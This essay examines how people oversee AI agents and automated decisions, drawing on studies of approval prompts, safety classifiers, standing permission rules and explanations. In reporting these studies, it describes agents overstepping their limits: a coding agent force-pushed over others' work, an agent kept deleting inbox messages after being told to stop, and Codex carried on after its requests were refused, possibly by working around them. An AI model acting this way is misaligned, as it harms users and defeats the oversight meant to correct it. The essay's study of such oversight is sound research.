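People who want a human to decide usually have two reasons, which they often conflate. They want accuracy, hoping that a person will catch the system's errors, and they want legitimacy, which depends on whether the decider is entitled to decide and must answer to the people affected.

If an automated reviewer never made a mistake about whether a patient met Medicare's coverage criteria, a physician would not need to repeat the check for accuracy. But the criteria reflect a choice about how much care the public should pay for, and applying them perfectly wouldn't entitle the reviewer to rewrite them. Similarly, Boston's school committee could not claim to compare timetables better than the solver, but its right to set start times came from the city's arrangements for running its schools. A study showing that the solver produced better timetables would not have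 transferred that right to the MIT team.

In Boston such a study would have run into trouble even earlier. An error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, so it requires an agreed right answer. Researchers can measure how much longer teenagers sleep after a later start, but they can't count errors in trading that sleep against a parent's lost pay until someone has decided how much lost pay the extra sleep is worth.

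The duty manager has the right to choose which homes to disconnect but could still choose disastrously. A body with the right to decide would be foolish to ignore evidence about errors, and it may respond by delegating a class of cases to software. The software's authority then comes from the delegation, which the body can reverse, and the error rate is only a good reason to delegate.

Ben Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimize systems that governments should not use. When critics say that an algorithm is flawed, officials can reply that a person makes the final decision. If that person can't correct the flaw in practice, the harm continues and that person gets the blame, while the agency and its vendor escape accountability. One of Green's examples is the Loomis case of 2016, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk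 score in sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. A judge can comply with that condition without knowing how much the score influenced her. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his point that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Some uses would be rejected at the first step, regardless of who was assigned to oversee the algorithm.

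Robodebt supports this proposal, because the department would have had to show that averaging identified overpayments, and it could not have done so. Boston is a harder case, because the school committee's vote did not prevent the protests. A public review would need to cover the likely results as well as the purpose. Review also takes time, and if the existing human process is worse than the algorithm, the delay will harm people. A public vote would be absurd for a private firm choosing an agent to manage its web domains.

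### Matching the decider to the decision

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes decision authority as a continuum, with people and software sharing it differently depending on context. Five features of a decision largely determine who should have final authority over it.

Approval can wait until after an action only if the action can be reversed. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal may step in afterwards at a cost $c$. She will do so only when the loss she prevents is greater than $c$. This arrangement suits a deletion that can be cancelled before it takes effect, but not the disclosure of a home address.

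The more severe the harm an action could cause, the higher the standard its approver should meet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that reviewers need adequate information, competence and time, and a practical ability to refuse. If an action could kill someone and the reviewer lacks one of these, blocking the action is usually better than relying on their approval.

Relevant knowledge is a reason to let someone decide, but a weaker one if they stand to gain from a particular answer. If people disagree about values, that is a reason to give the decision to a body accountable to them, even when an expert knows more. When there is too little time for that body, or any person, to decide, people have to make the contested choices in advance.

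These considerations can conflict. Cutting off 4,000 homes is dangerous and contested, which favours wide consultation, but the utility has only minutes to decide. The last column below gives the allocation that seems most defensible for each decision.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Severity | Disagreement about values | Time available | Who has the knowledge | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
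| Tell a buyer that a keyboard is available | Yes | Low | None | Minutes | The seller | Software, under the seller's standing rule |
| Give a buyer the seller's home address | No | Moderate | Little | Hours | The seller | The seller, each time |
| Delete a live database | Only with a backup or a delay | High | Little | Hours | Staff who run the system | A named person at the company, for that exact deletion |
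| Fire on a missile approaching a ship | No | Very high | Some, but settled beforehand | Seconds | The crew and the weapon's designers | Software, within limits the commander has set |
| End payment for nursing-home care | Partly | High | Some | Days | Clinicians who have examined the patient, and the patient | A clinician with no target tied to the projection, subject to the patient's appeal |
| Change school start times | Yes, at some cost | Moderate, for many families | High | Months | Families and schools | The school committee, after families have seen the timetable |
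| Disconnect 4,000 homes | The power cut, but not a death | Very high | High | Minutes | Network engineers, and households with medical equipment | The duty manager, following priorities the utility has already settled in public |
| Strike a building on a target list | No | Very high | High | Days | Analysts with recent images | The commander, and only after fresh verification |

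## How well people judge the actions they are asked to approve

Making a duty manager or a clinician the approver protects people only if the approver rejects the proposals that should be rejected. Two studies from August 2026 tested how well people do this when judging the actions of software agents. Anthropic measured whether people notice a dangerous command, and researcher Ting Yan measured whether they stop an agent from doing things nobody asked it to do.

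### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user for approval before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it said most of its other Claude apps would follow. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate language model) checks each potentially harmful action and either allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

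A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run because only the displayed text had changed.

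Testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

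A company that ran a command only if neither the person nor the classifier objected would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone.

The gain was this small partly because people and the classifier missed the same commands. Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. If people had been equally likely to catch a command whether or not the classifier caught it, they would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. Even with numbers this small, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A second check adds little when it fails in the same cases as the first, as happened with the five reviews at Minab.

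People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17 per cent of those that appeared early but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline among people is usually called *approval fatigue*, meaning that people pay less attention to each request after approving many others. Some of it may be because testers who click quickly get through more prompts and may have been less careful from the start.

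In ordinary use, people refuse 3 per cent of Claude Code's requests to take a single action. Most of those actions are harmless, so a careful user might refuse no more than that. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work. They may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. But the higher rate shows that these users are willing to refuse the agent, so general deference is a poor explanation for the 3 per cent.

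Many users have turned off at least some approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and had commercial reasons to want auto mode to succeed. It says teams and businesses using the mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Its article gives the counts but not the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was or how closely the commands resembled those Anthropic had built the classifier to block.

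The testers were also working on someone else's project, where a deleted database would not have affected them. An engineer checking her own company's customer records would probably read more closely. But the testers may also have taken more care than usual because they knew it was an evaluation. The 13.6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for any particular workplace, although only a very large correction would bring people near 89 per cent.

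A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so detection needs to be judged alongside false alarms. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, the version of the classifier then in use blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. There is no matching figure for the testers.

The experiment also tested whether reviewers could recognise danger, not whether they could tell if anyone wanted the action. Owners occasionally ask for dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, but nobody had asked for the command inserted in the test, so a reviewer could get the right answer by recognising danger alone. Real cases are harder to judge. When Anthropic ran the earlier classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier let 17 per cent through,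 or about nine. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change), and the agent took this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite other people's work. The user knows whether the request was meant to cover that, but a classifier has to infer it. Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them at the time, so attentive people do catch such actions.

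Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sensible, but it relies on careful review by people who, in the company's own data, mostly don't review carefully.

#### The comparison in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. An action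 counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

Unlike the tester study, this comparison takes account of what the user wanted. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the modes were equally safe. For example, imagine that each mode had the same number of sessions and that 63 in each contained a serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though harm was equally common in both. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

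### Choosing "ask"

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people control actions that are harmless but that they never requested. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

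One group of 34 participants approved or refused each action themselves. For a second group of 44, a model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

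Standing rules blocked the least overreach, at 39.6 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent for automated review and 59.6 per cent for people who decided case by case. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than case-by-case approval (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap of 14.5 points between standing rules and automated review is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

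Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under the rules, a person had approved 133 when the assistant asked. The other 15 ran automatically because a participant had chosen "allow".

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. "Ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". Someone who chooses "never" for private information has already decided about the bank statement and the messages, while someone who chooses "ask" must decide about them in the middle of a task, when there is a specific and useful-sounding reason for the agent to look. In Yan's data, people took an average of about nine seconds to make each of these later decisions.

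Participants' decisions also did not always match their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day began, they had said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an overreach action but then set a rule of "ask" for its category. When prompted, participants approved 24 of these 56 actions.

This table gives the share of prompts for each overreach action that people approved.

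| Overreach action | Case by case | Automated review first | Standing rule of "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
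| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column overstates the difference, because the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. Of all overreach actions under standing rules, including those the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60 per cent ran, compared with 40 per cent under case-by-case approval. The absence of the strictest participants therefore explains only part of the gap. People who had written a rule may have felt they had already taken precautions, but the experiment can't show whether that was the reason.

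In the middle column, the model referred all seven actions to people, who still approved them 46 per cent of the time. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to have software spot overreach and people rule on it.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. A traveller may be glad that the assistant thought of calling the airport, and Yan counts the call as overreach only because it wasn't among the assigned tasks. But excluding the call, approval rates were still 32, 40 and 61 per cent. The setting is a more important limitation, because nobody's real messages or money were at risk and the whole session took about 11 minutes. People might be more protective of their own bank statements. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar in the original sample.

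Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them up. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, which suggests that users' own reports are a poor measure of whether they are in control.

"Never" rules had a drawback too, since they blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Participants were reluctant to use "never" for private information, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" instead. Every proposed action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the tasks required, but participants had no way of knowing that when they set the rule.

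### Does it help to give reasons?

If reviewers approve too readily, a natural remedy is to show them why the system recommends an action. A team led from Harvard Business School tried this with MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a health competition and made 3,002 decisions. They made some decisions without AI help, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

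Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that evaluators with AI help were 19 per cent more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, and that the effect was greatest when it advised rejection. Evaluators screened better with AI help than alone, whether or not the recommendation came with a rationale. But adding a rationale made them more compliant without improving their decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the paper, in which explained recommendations to reject led evaluators to turn down more of the ideas that an expert panel would have advanced.

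*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, separates factual criteria from matters of opinion. When the model recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds, giving a rationale made no significant difference to whether evaluators followed the recommendation. On matters of opinion, they followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Whether someone should take an action is usually closer to a matter of opinion than to a checkable fact, so people asked to approve actions may be most swayed by reasons that are hardest to check.

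Other experiments have had milder results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, because participants followed good advice more often. Explanations did not help them reject bad advice. Participants overrode wrong recommendations 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

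*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked users' eyes as they reviewed a system's advice on a hospital rota. Users liked the explanations, but these did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or their confidence. They looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. Someone who reads the explanation instead of the plan is likely to miss whatever the explanation leaves out. An explanation of the 4,000-home plan, for example, would have covered megawatts and line loads but not ventilators, because the utility's software had no data on them.

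Explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports research in which people over-relied less when the effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation changed. An explanation is more useful when checking it takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. Pointing to the line in a contract where a payment limit appears would make checking easier, but a fluent paragraph on why a nursing-home patient has recovered probably would not, since checking it means examining the patient.

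### When a person improves the result

A reviewer who can overrule a system will correct some of its errors and add some of her own. Suppose the system is right in a share $a$ of yes-or-no cases. The reviewer overrules it in a share $d$ of the cases where it is wrong and a share $f$ of the cases where it is right. The share of correct final decisions is then

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)\,d,$$

which is greater than $a$ only if $(1-a)\,d > a f$. Take a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors, roughly the rate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. If the system is right 70 per cent of the time, she can wrongly overrule up to 17 per cent of its good recommendations before she does more harm than good. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, her limit is about 2 per cent.

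People who review an AI's decisions often make them less accurate. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reviews studies of radiologists reading scans, staff screening baggage and people matching faces to photographs. With AI assistance, they tend to do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would without them. Whether a hospital gains accuracy by having radiologists work with AI therefore depends on whether it would otherwise use the radiologists alone or the software alone.

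In an experiment summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found a trade-off between accuracy and people's willingness to use a system. In 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's results in a maths test from short personal profiles. They could get an estimate from either a statistical model or another person, and the researchers had matched the two estimates to be almost identical. When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66 per cent preferred the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points.

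The students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. More worryingly if reviewers are expected to catch serious errors, the students were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust it, they tended to change it by less. They were guessing strangers' test scores and probably had little information that the model didn't use, so they were in a much worse position than a nurse who has watched a patient try to stand.

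Reviewers can also get worse at catching errors the longer they use a system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. That reliance made them less able to spot even obvious errors when such a system later gave wrong guidance. He applies this to government offices, where productivity targets also discourage staff from questioning the system. This seems plausible given what happened at NaviHealth, but his evidence comes from experiments on reliance in general, not trials with officials.

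People can improve decisions under better conditions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested several kinds of recommendation on people making hiring decisions. One algorithm only made predictions, while others took account of how people respond to advice. Participants who had correctly answered every question about what the recommendations meant did better with the second kind than with plain predictions, but those who had got at least one question wrong did not. Both groups had performed equally well with plain predictions, so the difference was not simply due to hiring skill.

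The condition $(1-a)\,d > a f$ also treats all errors as equally bad. A lost database does far more harm than a needless refusal, so a reviewer who fails the test may still be worth having. But reviewing also takes time. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, and the rates from Anthropic's experiment apply. The classifier would miss about 11, and a person who then checked everything it had allowed would catch fewer than one of those. At five seconds a command, she would spend nearly 140 hours reading. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a similar theoretical result, in which the pay needed to keep a reviewer vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. Review is far more worthwhile if she reads only the few commands that touch live data, and even more so if she is fresh.

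Error rates don't determine who is entitled to decide, and some overrides counted as errors may be ethical judgements. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI marked down women or non-White applicants, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation, which made their decisions less profitable. However, suspecting bias doesn't guarantee a better decision. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports a study in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule an AI when its explanation highlighted gender, but those overrides were no more accurate than others.

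Chan also changed the lenders' incentives. When their bonuses depended on borrowers repaying, lenders still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations were purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. This suggests that these lenders could have judged the ethics of the recommendation but preferred not to know what it was based on.

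## Designing the point at which a person decides

The reviewers in most of those experiments could only accept or reject what the system showed them, at the moment it appeared. An organisation that sets up such a system can place the human decision earlier or later, ask for fewer decisions, and change what the reviewer sees before answering.

### How much the software does before it asks

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and designers can automate each to a different degree. Muse did all four when it sold Matt Robb's keyboard. Maven does most of the gathering and analysis and some of the choosing, but it does not fire weapons.

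An approval screen lets a person control whether an action is carried out. But if the software has already narrowed a hundred possibilities to one, the reviewer can only accept or reject it. The designer could give the reviewer more of the choice and still keep the fast data-gathering, for example by having the software show three workable plans in no particular order.

Dekker and Woods reproduce Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. At level 5 the software acts if the supervisor approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. According to STS Roundtable, Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Software that automatically fetches a recent photograph of a target gives the commander more control over the strike, but a single scale implies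 that more automation always means less human control.

### Four places to put the decision

| Placement | If nobody responds | Harm a person can still prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | Nothing happens | Any harm from acting | When waiting is itself harmful, or approvals are hurried |
| Waiting period with a veto | The action goes ahead | Any harm from acting, if someone objects in time | When silence means that nobody looked |
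| Standing rule, with exceptions sent to a person | Routine actions run and exceptions wait | Harm in the cases the rule picks out | In cases the rule's author did not foresee |
| Review afterwards | The action has already happened | Repeats, and damage that someone can undo | When the first occurrence does permanent harm |

Whether doing nothing is a safe default depends on how the organisation describes the action that needs approval. A nursing home patient whose file sits unread keeps her bed if a clinician must approve ending payment, but loses it if the clinician must approve each further week.

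*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing the approval points before an agent starts work. The agent declares what its task requires, including which steps a person has to confirm, such as sending an email, deploying a service or transferring money. The system then gives the agent no means of doing anything outside the declaration. Someone still has to notice if the declaration leaves out a necessary confirmation.

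Yan suggests a veto for reversible actions, with a short countdown during which the user can cancel and a chance to undo the action later. That seems reasonable, since a user who misses the countdown can still undo the action. A veto works less well for a process that unfolds over time. Dekker and Woods had working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers resolve invented incidents under proposed rules that let aircraft choose their own routes and had controllers step in only for exceptions. Stepping in early was hard to justify, because it reduced the traffic the airspace could carry and added to the controllers' workload. If they waited, they had to take over partway through a situation that might already be getting worse.

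Supervisors may also hold back because they don't know what the automation is about to do. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure how their own actions would interfere with automatic corrections and often let faults escalate.

A veto also requires a reliable way to stop the system. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A cancel button should therefore cut off the agent's access, not just send it another message.

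Several companies already use standing rules with exceptions, according to customer accounts published by Anthropic. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype at the self-driving company Nuro in which a small model approved the routine 90 per cent of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. An engineer at the software firm Gusto turns off auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts show that people find such rules workable, but they are poor evidence of safety because Anthropic chose the customers.

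The difficulty is defining an exception. Dekker and Woods use *anomaly* to mean a departure from what the process should be doing, and *exception* to mean a judgement that whoever is handling the situation isn't coping or soon won't be. A nursing-home stay of 20 days against a projection of 16.6 is an anomaly, which software can easily flag. It's an exception if the patient is getting weaker while her case manager defends the projection. Alarms usually go off at a measured threshold, which Dekker and Woods say tends to be too early or too late.

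Reviewing actions afterwards takes little work because the reviewer can check a sample. Suppose an agent carries out 600 actions a day, six of them bad in the same way, and a reviewer examines 50 at random each day. The chance that the reviewer has sampled at least one bad action is about 41 per cent on the first day and 88 per cent by the end of the fourth, when 24 bad actions have taken place. That many may be tolerable if the agent is mislabelling invoices, but not if it is sending home addresses to strangers.

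### Counting the reviewers

If every one of those 600 actions needs approval and a proper check takes four minutes, the checks take 40 hours, which would occupy five people for a full eight-hour day. A single reviewer working those eight hours would have 48 seconds for each request. That isn't long enough to open a customer's file and phone somebody, though it is longer than the roughly eight seconds per prompt taken by participants in Yan's study who approved every action themselves.

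The total changes if people review something other than single requests. The table's figures use three assumptions: one action in 20 is irreversible, an average plan contains 15 actions, and checking an average plan takes eight minutes.

| What people review | Items a day | Minutes each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 600 | 4 | 40 hours |
| The 10 per cent that a rule marks as sensitive | 60 | 4 | 4 hours |
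| Whole plans | 40 | 8 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Irreversible actions only | 30 | 4 | 2 hours |
| Plans, then each irreversible action | 70 | 8 or 4 | 7 hours 20 minutes |

Users refuse plans far more readily than single actions, as Anthropic's figures showed, and a plan makes it easier to see what a step is for. But one careless approval now allows 15 actions, and the software has to make sure the agent follows the plan it described. Checking along the way can limit the damage from an early mistake. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, though this preference isn't evidence that they caught more errors. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that working through a task step by step could reduce reliance on misleading advice,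 but users who made mistakes at intermediate steps sometimes went on to rely too little on the AI.

Limiting review to irreversible actions saves the most time. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit on shared scientific computers, where approval controls cover an agent's state-changing actions. That limit is wrong for personal data, because reading a private message changes nothing on the computer but is a disclosure that nobody can undo. Counting disclosures as irreversible would raise the figure of 30, perhaps by a lot.

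The last row appears to fit one person's eight-hour day, but requests don't arrive at an even pace. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, a reviewer who is busy for a share $\rho$ of the day and spends $s$ minutes on an average item keeps each one waiting for an average of

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s$$

minutes. Here $\rho$ is about 0.92 and $s$ about 6.3, which gives a wait of 69 minutes. A manager who sees the queue will ask the reviewer to speed up, and the eight-minute checks will shrink. The organisation needs a second reviewer even though the first one has 40 minutes to spare.

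### How practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then ran a survey with 115 responses, 107 of them to the questions about permissions. Among those 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve them by default. They were volunteers describing their own habits, so the real proportion of careful readers is probably lower.

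The type of action matters to them. About 77 per cent look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent at anything unexpected. While 98 per cent are more willing to grant read-only access, 62 per cent would never let an agent have sensitive data. A rule that only sorts requests into "read" and "write" would miss the distinction between sensitive data and other data.

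People also approve requests for reasons unrelated to what is being requested. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing similar permissions repeatedly, and another said he wouldn't read anything if he had three hours left to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers not to treat a run of approvals as a stable preference. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. The two recommendations are compatible as long as the software doesn't propose the rule in the middle of a long series of prompts.

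A refusal can be just as ambiguous. An interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found an acceptable alternative, which is often what a user wants after saying no. But a user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be ruling out only that action or every method that needs the password, and a single "Deny" button doesn't let the user specify which.

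A person refusing an agent's request could choose between two buttons. "Not this action" would leave the agent free to try something else, while "not this approach" would create a rule for the rest of the task. The rule has to describe an effect, such as using a particular password or deleting live data, because an agent can often reach the same effect with a different command. Enforcing this rule will be harder than blocking one command, and software will miss some of the other commands that have the same effect.

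### What belongs in an approval request

If the agent at PocketOS had asked before deleting the volume, but its request had shown only an identifier and "fix credential mismatch", Crane could easily have approved it. If the request had also stated the purpose in the words of whoever set the task, he would have seen a routine job in the test environment next to a permanent deletion, and the discrepancy might have stopped him. A request that named the people affected would have listed the rental firms that had customers arriving on Saturday morning.

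The request should also list alternatives, always including doing nothing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves a proposal because she expects it to be better than doing nothing, so it helps to state what would happen if no one acted. At PocketOS, doing nothing would have left a test copy broken until a developer looked at it.

Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be rolled back, and adding stronger warnings or an extra confirmation if it can't. A statement of what the system did not check is harder to write, because a program leaves almost everything unchecked. Its designers can at least list the unchecked facts most likely to matter, such as whether the volume held live data. Finally, the reviewer needs some evidence that doesn't come from the system proposing the action. An agent that has mistaken a live volume for a test volume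 will repeat the mistake in its summary, but the hosting company's record of what was using the volume could reveal it.

These recommendations come from past failures and from what practitioners say they want, and the evidence doesn't show how well they work as a set. Displaying the system's confidence has some experimental support. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), it helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42 per cent of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or the amount of it, so the essentials should fit on one screen, with the logs a click away.

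### Making approval harder to give by reflex

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. This is a technique called a *cognitive forcing function*, which interrupts a quick judgement so that people think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such techniques to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance on AI significantly more than giving people explanations did. They also found a trade-off between how well people performed and how much they liked and trusted the system. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and an organisation can't assume that all its reviewers do.

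A first answer helps only if the reviewer is prepared to stand by it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants had initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. By that estimate, if someone with a confidence of 2 switched half the time, someone with a confidence of 4 would switch a quarter of the time. The analysis was exploratory, and misplaced confidence could equally lead reviewers to keep a wrong answer. Still, asking reviewers to enter a first answer will probably achieve little if they only guess.

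Asking people to reflect after they see the recommendation seems less effective. In *Engaging with AI*, reflective questions prompted more critical thought, but participants still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

A second approver helps to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches 40 per cent of bad proposals, together they catch 64 per cent. If the second reads the same summary and sees that the first has signed it, the total may be barely above 40 per cent. The two should therefore answer separately and start from different sources. In Anthropic's experiment, adding a person to the classifier raised detection by less than one percentage point, so the effect of a second check should be measured before anyone relies on it. Using two approvers for only the 30 irreversible actions would add two hours a day.

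*Seeded test cases*, invented bad proposals mixed in with the real ones, are a sound way to measure how much any reviewer misses. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites related work on "reliance drills". The system must be unable to carry out a seeded action even if the reviewer approves it. Small samples give imprecise results, since a reviewer who catches 20 of 50 seeded cases might have a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 54 per cent. The test should also include some invented proposals that look odd but are harmless, so that it counts false alarms. Anthropic's experiment did not address whether reviewers are more careful when they know tests are coming.

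Whether an action is safe and whether it is wanted should be separate questions. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. A reviewer checking only for danger might have passed every edit. Most of the classifier errors that Anthropic examined also concerned consent rather than danger. This support is indirect, since neither source compares asking one question with asking two. Separating the questions also lets different people answer them.

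### The duty manager's screen

The utility's duty manager could see the following screen instead of a single green plan, assuming the equipment can last 20 minutes.

| Part of the screen | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Cut 6 megawatts within 20 minutes, before other equipment overheats |
| Plan A | Disconnect 4,000 homes, including 30 on the ventilator register |
| Plan B | Disconnect 4,000 homes, with those 30 replaced by 30 others |
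| Plan C | Switch off the warehouse's compressors for an hour (1.5 megawatts) and disconnect 3,000 homes, none on the register |
| Do nothing | Possible wider failure, blacking out 60,000 homes |
| Reversibility | Engineers can restore power in minutes, but nobody can reverse a death |
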